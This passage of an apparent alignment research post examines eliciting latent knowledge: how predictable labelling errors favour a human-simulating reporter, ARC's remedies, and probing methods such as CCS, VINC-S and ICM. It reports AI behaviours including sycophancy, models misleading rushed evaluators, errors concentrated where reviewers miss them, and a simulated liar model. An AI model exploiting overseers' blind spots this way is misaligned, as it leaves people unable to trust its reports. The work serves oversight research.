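The number of labels also matters when the penalty is a description length, because a reporter's description is counted only once, while every mismatch with a label adds to the total. Suppose the translator's description is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator's. At those probabilities, each predictable error adds about 6.6 extra bits to the translator's total, so roughly 1,500 errors, or 2% of 75,000 labels, cancel its advantage. Collecting more labels with the same error rate shifts the comparison further towards the simulator.

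Raising λ seems like an easy fix, since at λ = 1 the required gap falls to 0.02. But a heavy penalty also favours reporters that barely respond to the training data. Consider one that always answers "the diamond is safe". It is short and fast, and it never contradicts itself, so set its R to zero. If the labels say the diamond is missing in 30% of cases, the totals are as follows, again leaving out ρ:

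| Reporter | Total loss | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.02 + 0.5λ | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Human simulator | 0.8λ | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Always "safe" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Training selects the translator only when λ is between about 0.07 and 0.56. This range shrinks as ε grows and disappears when about 11% of the labels are predictably wrong. It also disappears if thefts are rare. If the diamond is labelled missing in only 3% of cases, always answering "safe" has a loss of 0.03, and training doesn't select the translator at any value of λ.

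A designer could penalise a reporter for never reporting a theft, since people expect some thefts to succeed. But the penalty would depend on people's expectations, which can also be wrong.

### When the human checks are wrong

In ARC's correlation penalty, a human judges whether the pattern in a reporter's answers is plausible. Suppose people believe that two alarms fail independently, but both actually draw power from the same cable. The translator reports that the alarms usually fail together, and the human judges this implausible. A reporter that uses human beliefs to fill in whatever the camera doesn't show would report independent failures and pass.

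In the earlier example with three reporters, the translator's inconsistency was zero. Suppose mistaken human checks raise it to 0.2 and nothing else changes. As before, a is the weight on inconsistency, and b is the weight on computing time and complexity combined.

| Reporter | Inconsistency | Cost | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1 | 1 | a + b |
| Intermediate-model reporter | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1a + 2b |
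| Direct translator | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2a + 10b |

The translator's total is now higher than the intermediate-model reporter's by 0.1a + 8b, which is positive for any positive weights. The translator can still have a lower total than the human simulator, but no pair of positive weights gives it the lowest total overall. Ranking the penalties in strict order doesn't help, because the translator does worse than the intermediate-model reporter on both.

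Even human errors too small to rule out the translator make it harder to select. If the translator's inconsistency is c, it beats the intermediate-model reporter only when a/b is above 8/(0.1 − c). This threshold is 80 when c is zero, 160 when c is 0.05 and 800 when c is 0.09. When c reaches 0.1, no value of a/b is high enough. Choosing the checks adversarially, as ARC suggests, could make this worse, because a translator is most likely to fail the checks on which people are mistaken.

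The commenter who favoured tuning the weights in the 2022 exchange accepted that, if the labels contain systematic errors, a high enough inconsistency penalty would push training towards the wrong reporter, even one that needs an intermediate model almost as large as the predictor. This is worse than ARC's original counterexample, in which training favours the intermediate model because it is so much smaller than the predictor.

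A check would avoid the problem if it always gave the translator the lowest expected inconsistency, but the exchange did not settle whether such a check exists. Christiano and colleagues had written in 2021 that they had very little idea whether human errors would be fatal to consistency-based methods.

A check that imposes no constraints gives the translator the lowest possible score, but it gives every other reporter the same score. To distinguish the translator from the others, a check has to use human beliefs that the designer can be sure are true. That a diamond can't be in two places at once seems to be one of these beliefs. Beliefs about how tampering works are much less certain, and they are probably the ones needed to detect a human simulator.

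### How people err when they evaluate AI output

Nobody has measured ε for questions about a predictor that knows far more than its labellers. Recent studies of people who evaluate AI output suggest that ε could be well above 2% on difficult material, but they don't show how many of the errors a reporter could predict.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of three AI agents' ratings of teaching videos, then asked experts to check the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives, where the AI had missed something, so a learner could exploit the difference by leaving things out. The experts revised their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI was right (17%) or wrong (21%), so many of the errors they noticed would not have changed a label based on those ratings.

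Sycophancy is a clearer example of a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. A learner can often tell from the text alone whether a response matches them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the bias towards such matching responses passes from the labels into the reward, and training then amplifies it.

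Training against human judgement can also change which errors remain. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If training removes every mistake the reviewers catch, 90% of the remaining mistakes are of the second kind, and the reviewers' overall catch rate falls from 50% to 18%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) expects something like this when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. There is some evidence for this concern. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled evaluators who lacked time or expertise into overestimating the models' performance.

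So ε depends on which questions people have to answer. The UK AISI post proposes a form of debate that tolerates human errors on a share ε of questions, even if no one knows which ones. It points out that this share could be small for the questions people normally receive and much larger for the ones trained debaters ask. If people get one ordinary question in 1,000 wrong, but half of the debaters' questions come from that thousandth, people will get half of the debaters' questions wrong. In the vault, the search for a convincing plan could raise ε in the same way.

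A commenter on the post asked how anyone could verify ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time, which gives some information about ε if the distribution of questions is known. The other was to raise the tolerated share of errors until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This method bases the tolerance on what is useful and doesn't ensure that the real error rate is below it.

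### Why ARC put data errors second

If the penalty doesn't favour either reporter, any predictable labelling error favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their plan therefore requires zero systematic error in some sense, but they spend most of their report on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The regularisers are meant to change that bias.

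They give three reasons. First, they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate bad labels, while the wrong inductive bias looks more like a fundamental obstacle. Second, ordinary training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels, so the training method probably has to change anyway, and nobody knows yet what data the new method will need. Third, a method that favours the translator on perfect data will still find it when errors are rare enough. The left-hand side of the inequality above is the error rate the method can tolerate, so it makes sense to find out how large that is before deciding whether human labels are good enough.

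Some writers consider data errors the core of the problem. ARC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. His *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* discusses training an AI on labels that a person called User2 supplies by pressing a button. ARC reads Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about contemporary machine learning but not about sufficiently powerful AI, because the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". To predict the button presses as well as possible, the classifier has to model the person who presses the button.

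Christiano and colleagues reply that "best possible" might refer to the simplest or most natural classifier, or to the one that would predict best if the training set were extended. They argue that their focus on inductive bias is reasonable under any of these readings. That seems right for a finite set of correct labels, where modelling User2 doesn't improve the fit. But Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger as the dataset grows, because a large dataset probably contains some mistakes, and a reporter can fit the predictable ones better by modelling the person who made them. ARC's ranking therefore depends on whether its remedies can keep those mistakes within the margin.

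### Penalising only confident disapproval

ARC's first remedy is a less strict loss. A reporter trained to imitate human answers lowers its loss by copying every arbitrary habit in them. If labellers usually say "on the pedestal" when "in the room" would be equally true, a simulator that predicts their wording fits better than a translator that doesn't. ARC would instead generate an alternative to each answer and give the reporter a loss of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise, so either wording would get a loss of 0.

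ARC acknowledges that if a reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the vault and the diamond stays, it is hard to call the reporter unambiguously wrong. ARC's solution is to estimate probabilities from the reporter's answers about many sampled outcomes, as its correlation penalty does.

Arbitrary differences and cases where people are unsure don't add to this loss, so ε shrinks to the share of cases in which people confidently reject a true answer. The loss doesn't help with the glass replica, where the labellers are confident and wrong. The *EduPanel* experts objected to 10% of correct outputs, which gives a rough idea of how often this could happen on difficult judgements. If all of those objections were predictable, a penalty weight of 0.1 would require a gap of more than 1.

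### Using AI critics

ARC would also train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement could be mistaken. It doesn't matter if the critic often leaves people too unsure to judge, as long as enough cases remain in which they are confident and right. ARC mentions an error rate of one in a billion, which it doesn't consider extraordinary if someone is pointing out possible mistakes. It also expects criticism to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict what will happen and what people will think. However, a sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, and ARC relies on methods such as debate to prevent that.

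Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a much simpler form of AI help. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model whose answers they knew were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received guidelines from GPT-4 on how to check that answer.

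The guidelines didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

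This is a weak test of ARC's proposal, because the guidelines came from the same model that had made the mistakes. Experts thought only 39% of the guidelines for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, whereas ARC's critic would know the truth and have an incentive to reveal it. But the experiment shows how AI help can create systematic errors. If people tend to accept what an assistant tells them, a reporter can predict their mistakes from the assistant's mistakes. An early experiment by Recchia and colleagues was slightly more encouraging. People who talked to a chatbot answered 69% of questions correctly, or 73% if they also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The chatbot alone scored 75%.

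Another approach is to model people's errors and correct for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this "inverting" a model of human behaviour, and warns that new biases may become relevant as rating tasks get harder. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the person believed the AI had done. A "safe" label for the replica would then count as a label for a vault that contains a real diamond. But the designer would need to know what the labeller believed, and a "safe" label is the same whether that belief was true or false.

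### Training on fewer labels

If a reporter can learn from fewer examples, people have fewer chances to make mistakes in labelling them. In ARC's example, a reporter that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The chance that all 10,000 labels are correct is only 37% at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but it rises to 90% at 1 in 100,000.

ARC doubts that this would be enough. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor could speed up learning, but the predictor already contains a model of people, so sharing could also make the human simulator easier to learn. The hardest cases are also those where translation is complicated, and a complicated translation usually takes a lot of data to learn. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so 10,000 labels can't justify a description longer than 10,000 bits, and a translator for a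 very large predictor could need many more.

### Finding the labels that matter

The last remedy is to take extreme care with only a few labels. If a small number of errors determines which reporter training finds, those labels should have an unusually large influence on the result. The designer could search for them automatically, then discard them or relabel them more carefully. ARC suggests measuring which training examples affect the reporter's answers in situations outside the training set where the two reporters would disagree.

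Influence functions estimate such effects without retraining. For a linear probe, let p be its probability of "safe" and y the label, which is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "gone". If training example j counts slightly more, the loss on test example t changes at a rate of

−(pₜ − yₜ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) × s

where s measures how similar the two examples' activations are, after adjusting for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Suppose both examples show a replica in the dark and s is 1. The training label wrongly says "safe", and the probe gives that example a probability of 0.8. It gives the test example 0.9, and the correct test label is "gone". The influence is −(0.9)(−0.2) = 0.18, so the bad training label increases the test loss. If the person who labelled the test example made the same mistake, the influence is −(−0.1)(−0.2) = −0.02, and the bad label appears to help.

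ARC's version can avoid this problem by measuring influence on the answer itself, which requires no test label. It would then flag good labels as well as bad ones, and someone would have to tell them apart. A widespread error is also harder to find than a rare one. If many similar labels have already trained the probe to make the same mistake, so that it gives the bad training example a probability of 0.99, that example's influence falls from 0.18 to 0.009.

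Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, used influence functions to look for bad labels in two experiments, both with trusted test labels. In the first, they relabelled 20% of the nines as fours in a set of handwritten fours and nines. At one threshold, their method flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. In the second, on chest X-rays, mislabelled images tended to have higher scores, which is weaker evidence. But Jørgensen and colleagues chose the mislabelled nines at random, so nothing in an image showed whether its label would be wrong, and a human simulator couldn't have copied those errors case by case.

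Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied errors that a learner can predict. They took 15,000 human comparisons of AI responses and changed some labels to favour longer responses in one test and more sycophantic ones in another. Influence scores detected the changed labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. They also searched the original data for labels that favoured length. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

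That would make relabelling considerably more efficient, but it is far from the one error in a billion that ARC has in mind. Min and colleagues also had to know which bias they were looking for. To find labels that favoured length, they built a test set in which the better response was always concise, and the AUROC fell to 0.62 when they used a test set from a different source. Nobody knows what the equivalent test set would contain for an undetectable theft.

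Relabelling also assumes that labellers will find on a second look what they missed on the first. Better lighting would probably expose the glass replica. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had 20 minutes per question to check the AI's answers, and when those answers were wrong, the extra time made them more confident in the mistake.

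## Probes trained to be consistent under negation and paraphrase

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe using only the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Because the probe is trained without labels, it can't copy labeling mistakes. The negation rule also doesn't depend on people's beliefs about how the world works, unlike ARC's correlation checks, which a direct translator could fail because those beliefs were wrong. But the rule is much easier to satisfy, since even someone who wrongly believes the diamond is safe satisfies it by denying that the diamond is gone.

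### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

1. Complete each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". One text in each contrast pair is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer.
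3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The loss rewards probabilities that are consistent and confident.
5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and check whether the result is above 0.5.
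6. Work out which end of the scale means "true".

Step 3 is necessary because the two texts differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. Suppose a toy model has two activations. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. A probe that read only the first activation would be perfectly consistent and confident, but useless for telling true texts from false ones. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the average activations are (5, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (−5, 0) for the "No" texts. Subtracting each average from its own group makes the first activation 0 for every text and leaves the second unchanged.

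But if every correct answer were "Yes", the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove the truth too. If 90% were "Yes", the subtraction would shrink the second activation of a true "Yes" text from 1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) showed that CCS can fail when the answers are unbalanced, and argued that a method that depends on balanced answers isn't truly unsupervised.

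The loss for one pair has two terms:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Training minimises the average of their sum over all pairs. If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. Other answers compare as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
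|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has no consistency loss, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term. A probe trained on the confidence term alone could answer 0 to everything.

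The last two rows have the same total, so training can just as easily produce a probe that is backwards. Burns and colleagues describe a way to detect this without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side. In their experiments, they instead scored both orientations against the test labels and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50%. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) later used conjunctions to remove this last dependence on labels.

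### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by current standards, on ten public datasets. The questions covered review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, phrased each in about nine ways, and trained their probes on 60% of the examples. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

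The table gives the accuracies for the other five. Calibrated zero-shot means asking the model directly and shifting the threshold so that half its answers fall on each side. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on correct labels. The PCA column is for a simpler method explained below.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on the same pairs | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
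| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat direct questioning by four points on average, with T5 contributing almost two-thirds of that gain. CCS fell 12.5 points short of the supervised probe, so it missed a lot of information that a linear probe could read from the activations.

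Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers get worse. They started the prompt with a series of absurdly wrong answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly to 83.8%. This is suggestive, but the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to give answers it "knew" were false. CCS was also robust only on the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On those of the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

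The more recent *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reran CCS as a baseline and found less favourable results. CCS scored 67% on mathematics problems from GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 53% on Alpaca. These figures are for the best layer and the better orientation, which favours CCS.

### How much the consistency loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the two halves of each pair differ most, after the subtraction in step 3. PCA scored within about a point of CCS, even though it has no loss function for consistency. In January 2024, a reviewer commenting on Collin Burns's *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022) cited this comparison and an argument by Scott Emmons, and concluded that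 CCS works mainly because of the contrast pairs, from which several standard methods can find the direction.

That seems right about the CCS loss. It doesn't follow that consistency is unimportant, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards consistency too. The research group EleutherAI, in *VINC-S* (2024), explained this with a standard identity. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores that a direction gives to the two halves,

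Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The two variances are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance is negative when one half scores high and the other low, which resembles consistency. But PCA adds these up, so enough variance can make up for a lack of consistency. Here are three invented directions:

| What the direction represents | Variance of each half | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Relative inconsistency |
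|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, with exactly opposite scores | 4 | −4 | 16 | 0 |
| Something unrelated in the two halves | 9 | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| The topic, identical in the two halves | 25 | 25 | 0 | 2 |

PCA ignores the topic, however salient it is, but prefers the unrelated feature to truth. The last column comes from a 2025 reanalysis. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, argue that what matters is how small the sum of the two scores is relative to the scores themselves:

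relative inconsistency = sum of (s⁺ + s⁻)² over all pairs / sum of s² over all texts

By this measure, truth has the best value in the table.

Schouten and Bloem arrived at the idea by removing each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was between 87% and 100%. With only the confidence term, accuracy was still 81% to 100%, but with only the consistency term it fell to 60% to 70%. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 74% when they fixed the length of the weights and removed every direction in which the activations didn't vary. This ruled out the obvious explanation for the drop, that the probe had collapsed to answering 0.5.

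Their explanation is that many directions vary only a little, which by itself makes them look consistent. If a direction gives the two halves scores of 0.01 and 0.02, the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.505, and the consistency loss is about 0.00006. A direction that gives 3 and −2 separates the halves far better, but its loss is 0.005, about 90 times higher. The confidence term keeps the probe away from the nearly constant directions by favouring salient ones. An L2 penalty also favours salient directions, and both carry the risk that something other than truth is more salient.

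How much consistency adds therefore depends on whether truth is already the most salient difference between the halves. It often is at the token that gives the answer, where Burns and colleagues placed their probes. When Schouten and Bloem moved the probe to the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three of nine datasets. On these three, CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%, and directions chosen for relative consistency scored between 93% and 99%. Truth was the second principal component on two of the three.

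Solving an eigenvalue problem also gives relative consistency exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, as it does with CCS. The solution is a ranked list of directions, which a designer can check to see whether one stands out. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out. The top one was no better than guessing at picking the right answer, and turned out to represent sentiment. For "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction was 70% accurate. Because both directions were consistent, Schouten and Bloem had to read examples and check labels to find this out. They also cite a proof that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss.

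### Random probes and inconsistent ones

Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) provides a different baseline. Roger found that untrained CCS probes, with random weights, averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is possible partly because Burns and colleagues' method of choosing the orientation turns a probe that is wrong 75% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points seem fair, and 50% is clearly the wrong baseline for the easy datasets.

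Roger also measured the CCS loss on questions outside the training set. It was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. The probes had overfitted and often confidently called both halves of a pair true, or both false, yet their answers were mostly right. For example, if p⁺ is 0.99 and p⁻ is 0.90, the loss is very high (0.79 + 0.81 = 1.60), but step 5 gives (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, so the answer is still "Yes". As Fry, Fallows and colleagues point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), the answer depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, and CCS can work even when its probabilities cluster around 0.5. So the accuracy of CCS on new questions is not evidence that its probes obey the negation rule there. To get probes that do, Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation.

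### Adding paraphrases

Truth should also survive rewording. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, adds this requirement to PCA on contrast pairs. It starts from several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation, and looks for the direction, of length 1, that maximises

α × variance − β × paraphrase spread + γ × negation consistency + σ × supervision

Variance here means how much the average score of a group of paraphrases varies between groups, and paraphrase spread is the variance within a group. Three paraphrases that score 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 have a spread of about 0.03, while three that score 4, 1 and 1 have the same average but a spread of 2. Negation consistency is minus twice the covariance between a statement's average score and its negation's. The optional supervision term rewards a gap between the average activations of labelled true and false statements. Every term is quadratic in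 the direction, so this too is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It trained the probes on easy questions where the models didn't make these errors and tested them on hard questions where the models did. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. All the best settings included the variance term and none included the negation consistency term, which lowered the average AUROC across layers. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly, if at all.

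EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". One limitation is that the probes read activations after a proposed answer, a position the fine-tuning hadn't covered. There is also reason to expect little from paraphrases. They can rule out a probe that reacts to particular words, but a probe for what people believe would pass about as easily as a probe for the truth, because rewording a statement seldom changes people's opinions about it.

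### Burns's case for a short list of candidates

Burns accepts that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes, but thinks the problem is solvable because few features behave like truth. A language model mostly represents things that help it predict text. Knowing whether a statement is true helps with many texts, and so does knowing whether people think it is true. Knowing whether Bill Gates would believe the statement rarely helps, so a model probably won't represent that consistently unless the prompt mentions it.

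If so, a designer could list the candidates by running CCS, then running it again to find a feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns guessed that choosing among them would take one to three more bits of information, and wasn't worried even if it took ten, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates.

Roger tried something similar, training probes one after another with each new direction at right angles to all the previous ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Mixtures of these directions also often work, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million candidates. Burns objected that the directions may all sort statements in the same way. If true statements sit at (1, 1, …, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), every coordinate is a perfect classifier at right angles to the others,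 but there is only one feature. Counting features would require comparing the probes' answers on questions where truth and popular belief differ, and Roger's datasets weren't designed for that.

Burns sketches two ways to supply the missing bits of information. One, which Beth Barnes suggested, uses questions too hard for people to answer. On these, a probe for what a human would say should stay near 50%, while a probe for the beliefs of a superhuman model should give confident answers. The designer could then use the probe chosen this way on questions where people are confidently wrong.

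But confidence is a poor proxy for knowledge. A feature for what a very opinionated person would say might be more confident than the model's own beliefs, and a feature for what an expert would say would also be more confident than one for what an ordinary person would say. ARC's intermediate-model reporter poses the same problem because it also goes slightly beyond human knowledge. The CCS probes in Roger's experiments were often confident without good reason.

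The other sketch concerns a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Suppose the designer has found both this feature and the model's beliefs but can't tell which is which. The two disagree exactly where the misaligned AI would lie. Burns conjectures that lying requires keeping track of the lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the simulated liar's activations than from those representing the model's beliefs. This argument depends on the lies being deliberate.

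No one has really tested any of this, and it may be too early to. Burns suspected that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would call true and nothing more. A model could also have superhuman knowledge without computing whether a given sentence is true, in which case no probe could find the answer. Burns thought prompting or small changes in training could fix that, for instance by showing the model correct answers to a series of questions that humans can't answer.

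### Whether one direction works everywhere

The plan also assumes that a model represents truth in much the same way for different kinds of statement. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, which only requires doing better than chance. By this very low standard, the Llama-2-7B probes failed on every topic, the Llama-3.1-8B probes succeeded on four, and the Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct probes succeeded on all six.

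Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently. Schouten and Bloem's results make me doubt this.

They studied the same Llama-2-7B on statements about cities, but gave their method affirmative and negated versions together. They found one direction for truth, another for whether the statement would be true without the "not", and a third for the presence of the "not". The model did represent truth consistently on this topic, at least in the layer they chose. Training a probe only on affirmative statements cannot separate the first two directions.

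The choice of layer may also matter for Llama-3.1-8B, which Bao and colleagues probed around layer 12. In the instruction-tuned version, Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 is a transitional stage, where a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explain about a third of the variance related to truth. In later layers, they found that the direction that doesn't reverse dominates.

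*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tested CCS probes on pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. It measured how often a probe accepted both statements in a pair or rejected both, and ran a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, the control made the scores worse, so those probes depended on the meaning of "not" rather than just the presence of an extra word. But a probe could do well on such pairs by tracking which statements people approve of.

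Other logical combinations caused less trouble. Bao and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B, now trained on both affirmative and negated statements, worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also transferred to question answering. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that about a fifth of the rejected answers were also correct. Bao and colleagues caution that their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, and none of these tests separates the two.

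Probes transfer poorly to statements that take several steps to check. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple facts about cities did well on negations and conjunctions but poorly on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, against 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities. The model's activations therefore did contain the information, but in a direction that training on the two-city version didn't find. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, and the truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers than the truth of simple facts. These results are discouraging for easy-to-hard generalisation because the probes transferred poorly even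 without labelling mistakes.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the best direction without the question. The question also helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it was included. Roger found that CCS on GPT-J's last layer became much less accurate when a remark such as "That's right!" was added, while a supervised probe was unaffected. CCS was more robust when it used activations from eight layers earlier, perhaps because the last layer of such a model mainly holds information for predicting the next word.

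## Searching for a set of labels that fits together

CCS requires a probe's answers to fit together within each contrast pair, while internal coherence maximisation (ICM) requires labels to fit together across a whole dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced ICM to train a language model on its own labels. The method takes a set of unlabelled statements, searches for the combination of "true" and "false" labels that the model can best predict from one another, and fine-tunes the model on that combination. It uses the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False" instead of the model's activations, so it doesn't need a probe.

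### Scoring a set of labels

Mutual predictability is a measure of how well the model predicts each label from all the others. To compute it for one example, the method puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. It then adds these up over the dataset. Logical consistency is a separate check for contradictions, such as two different answers to a maths problem that both carry the label "true". For a labelled set D, the score is

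U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = sum of log p(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples)

I(D) = number of contradictions, counting each contradictory pair in both directions

The weight α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* starts with α = 50 and sometimes lowers it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

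1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. With invented probabilities, four possible sets of labels compare as follows:

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score at α = 50 |
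|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

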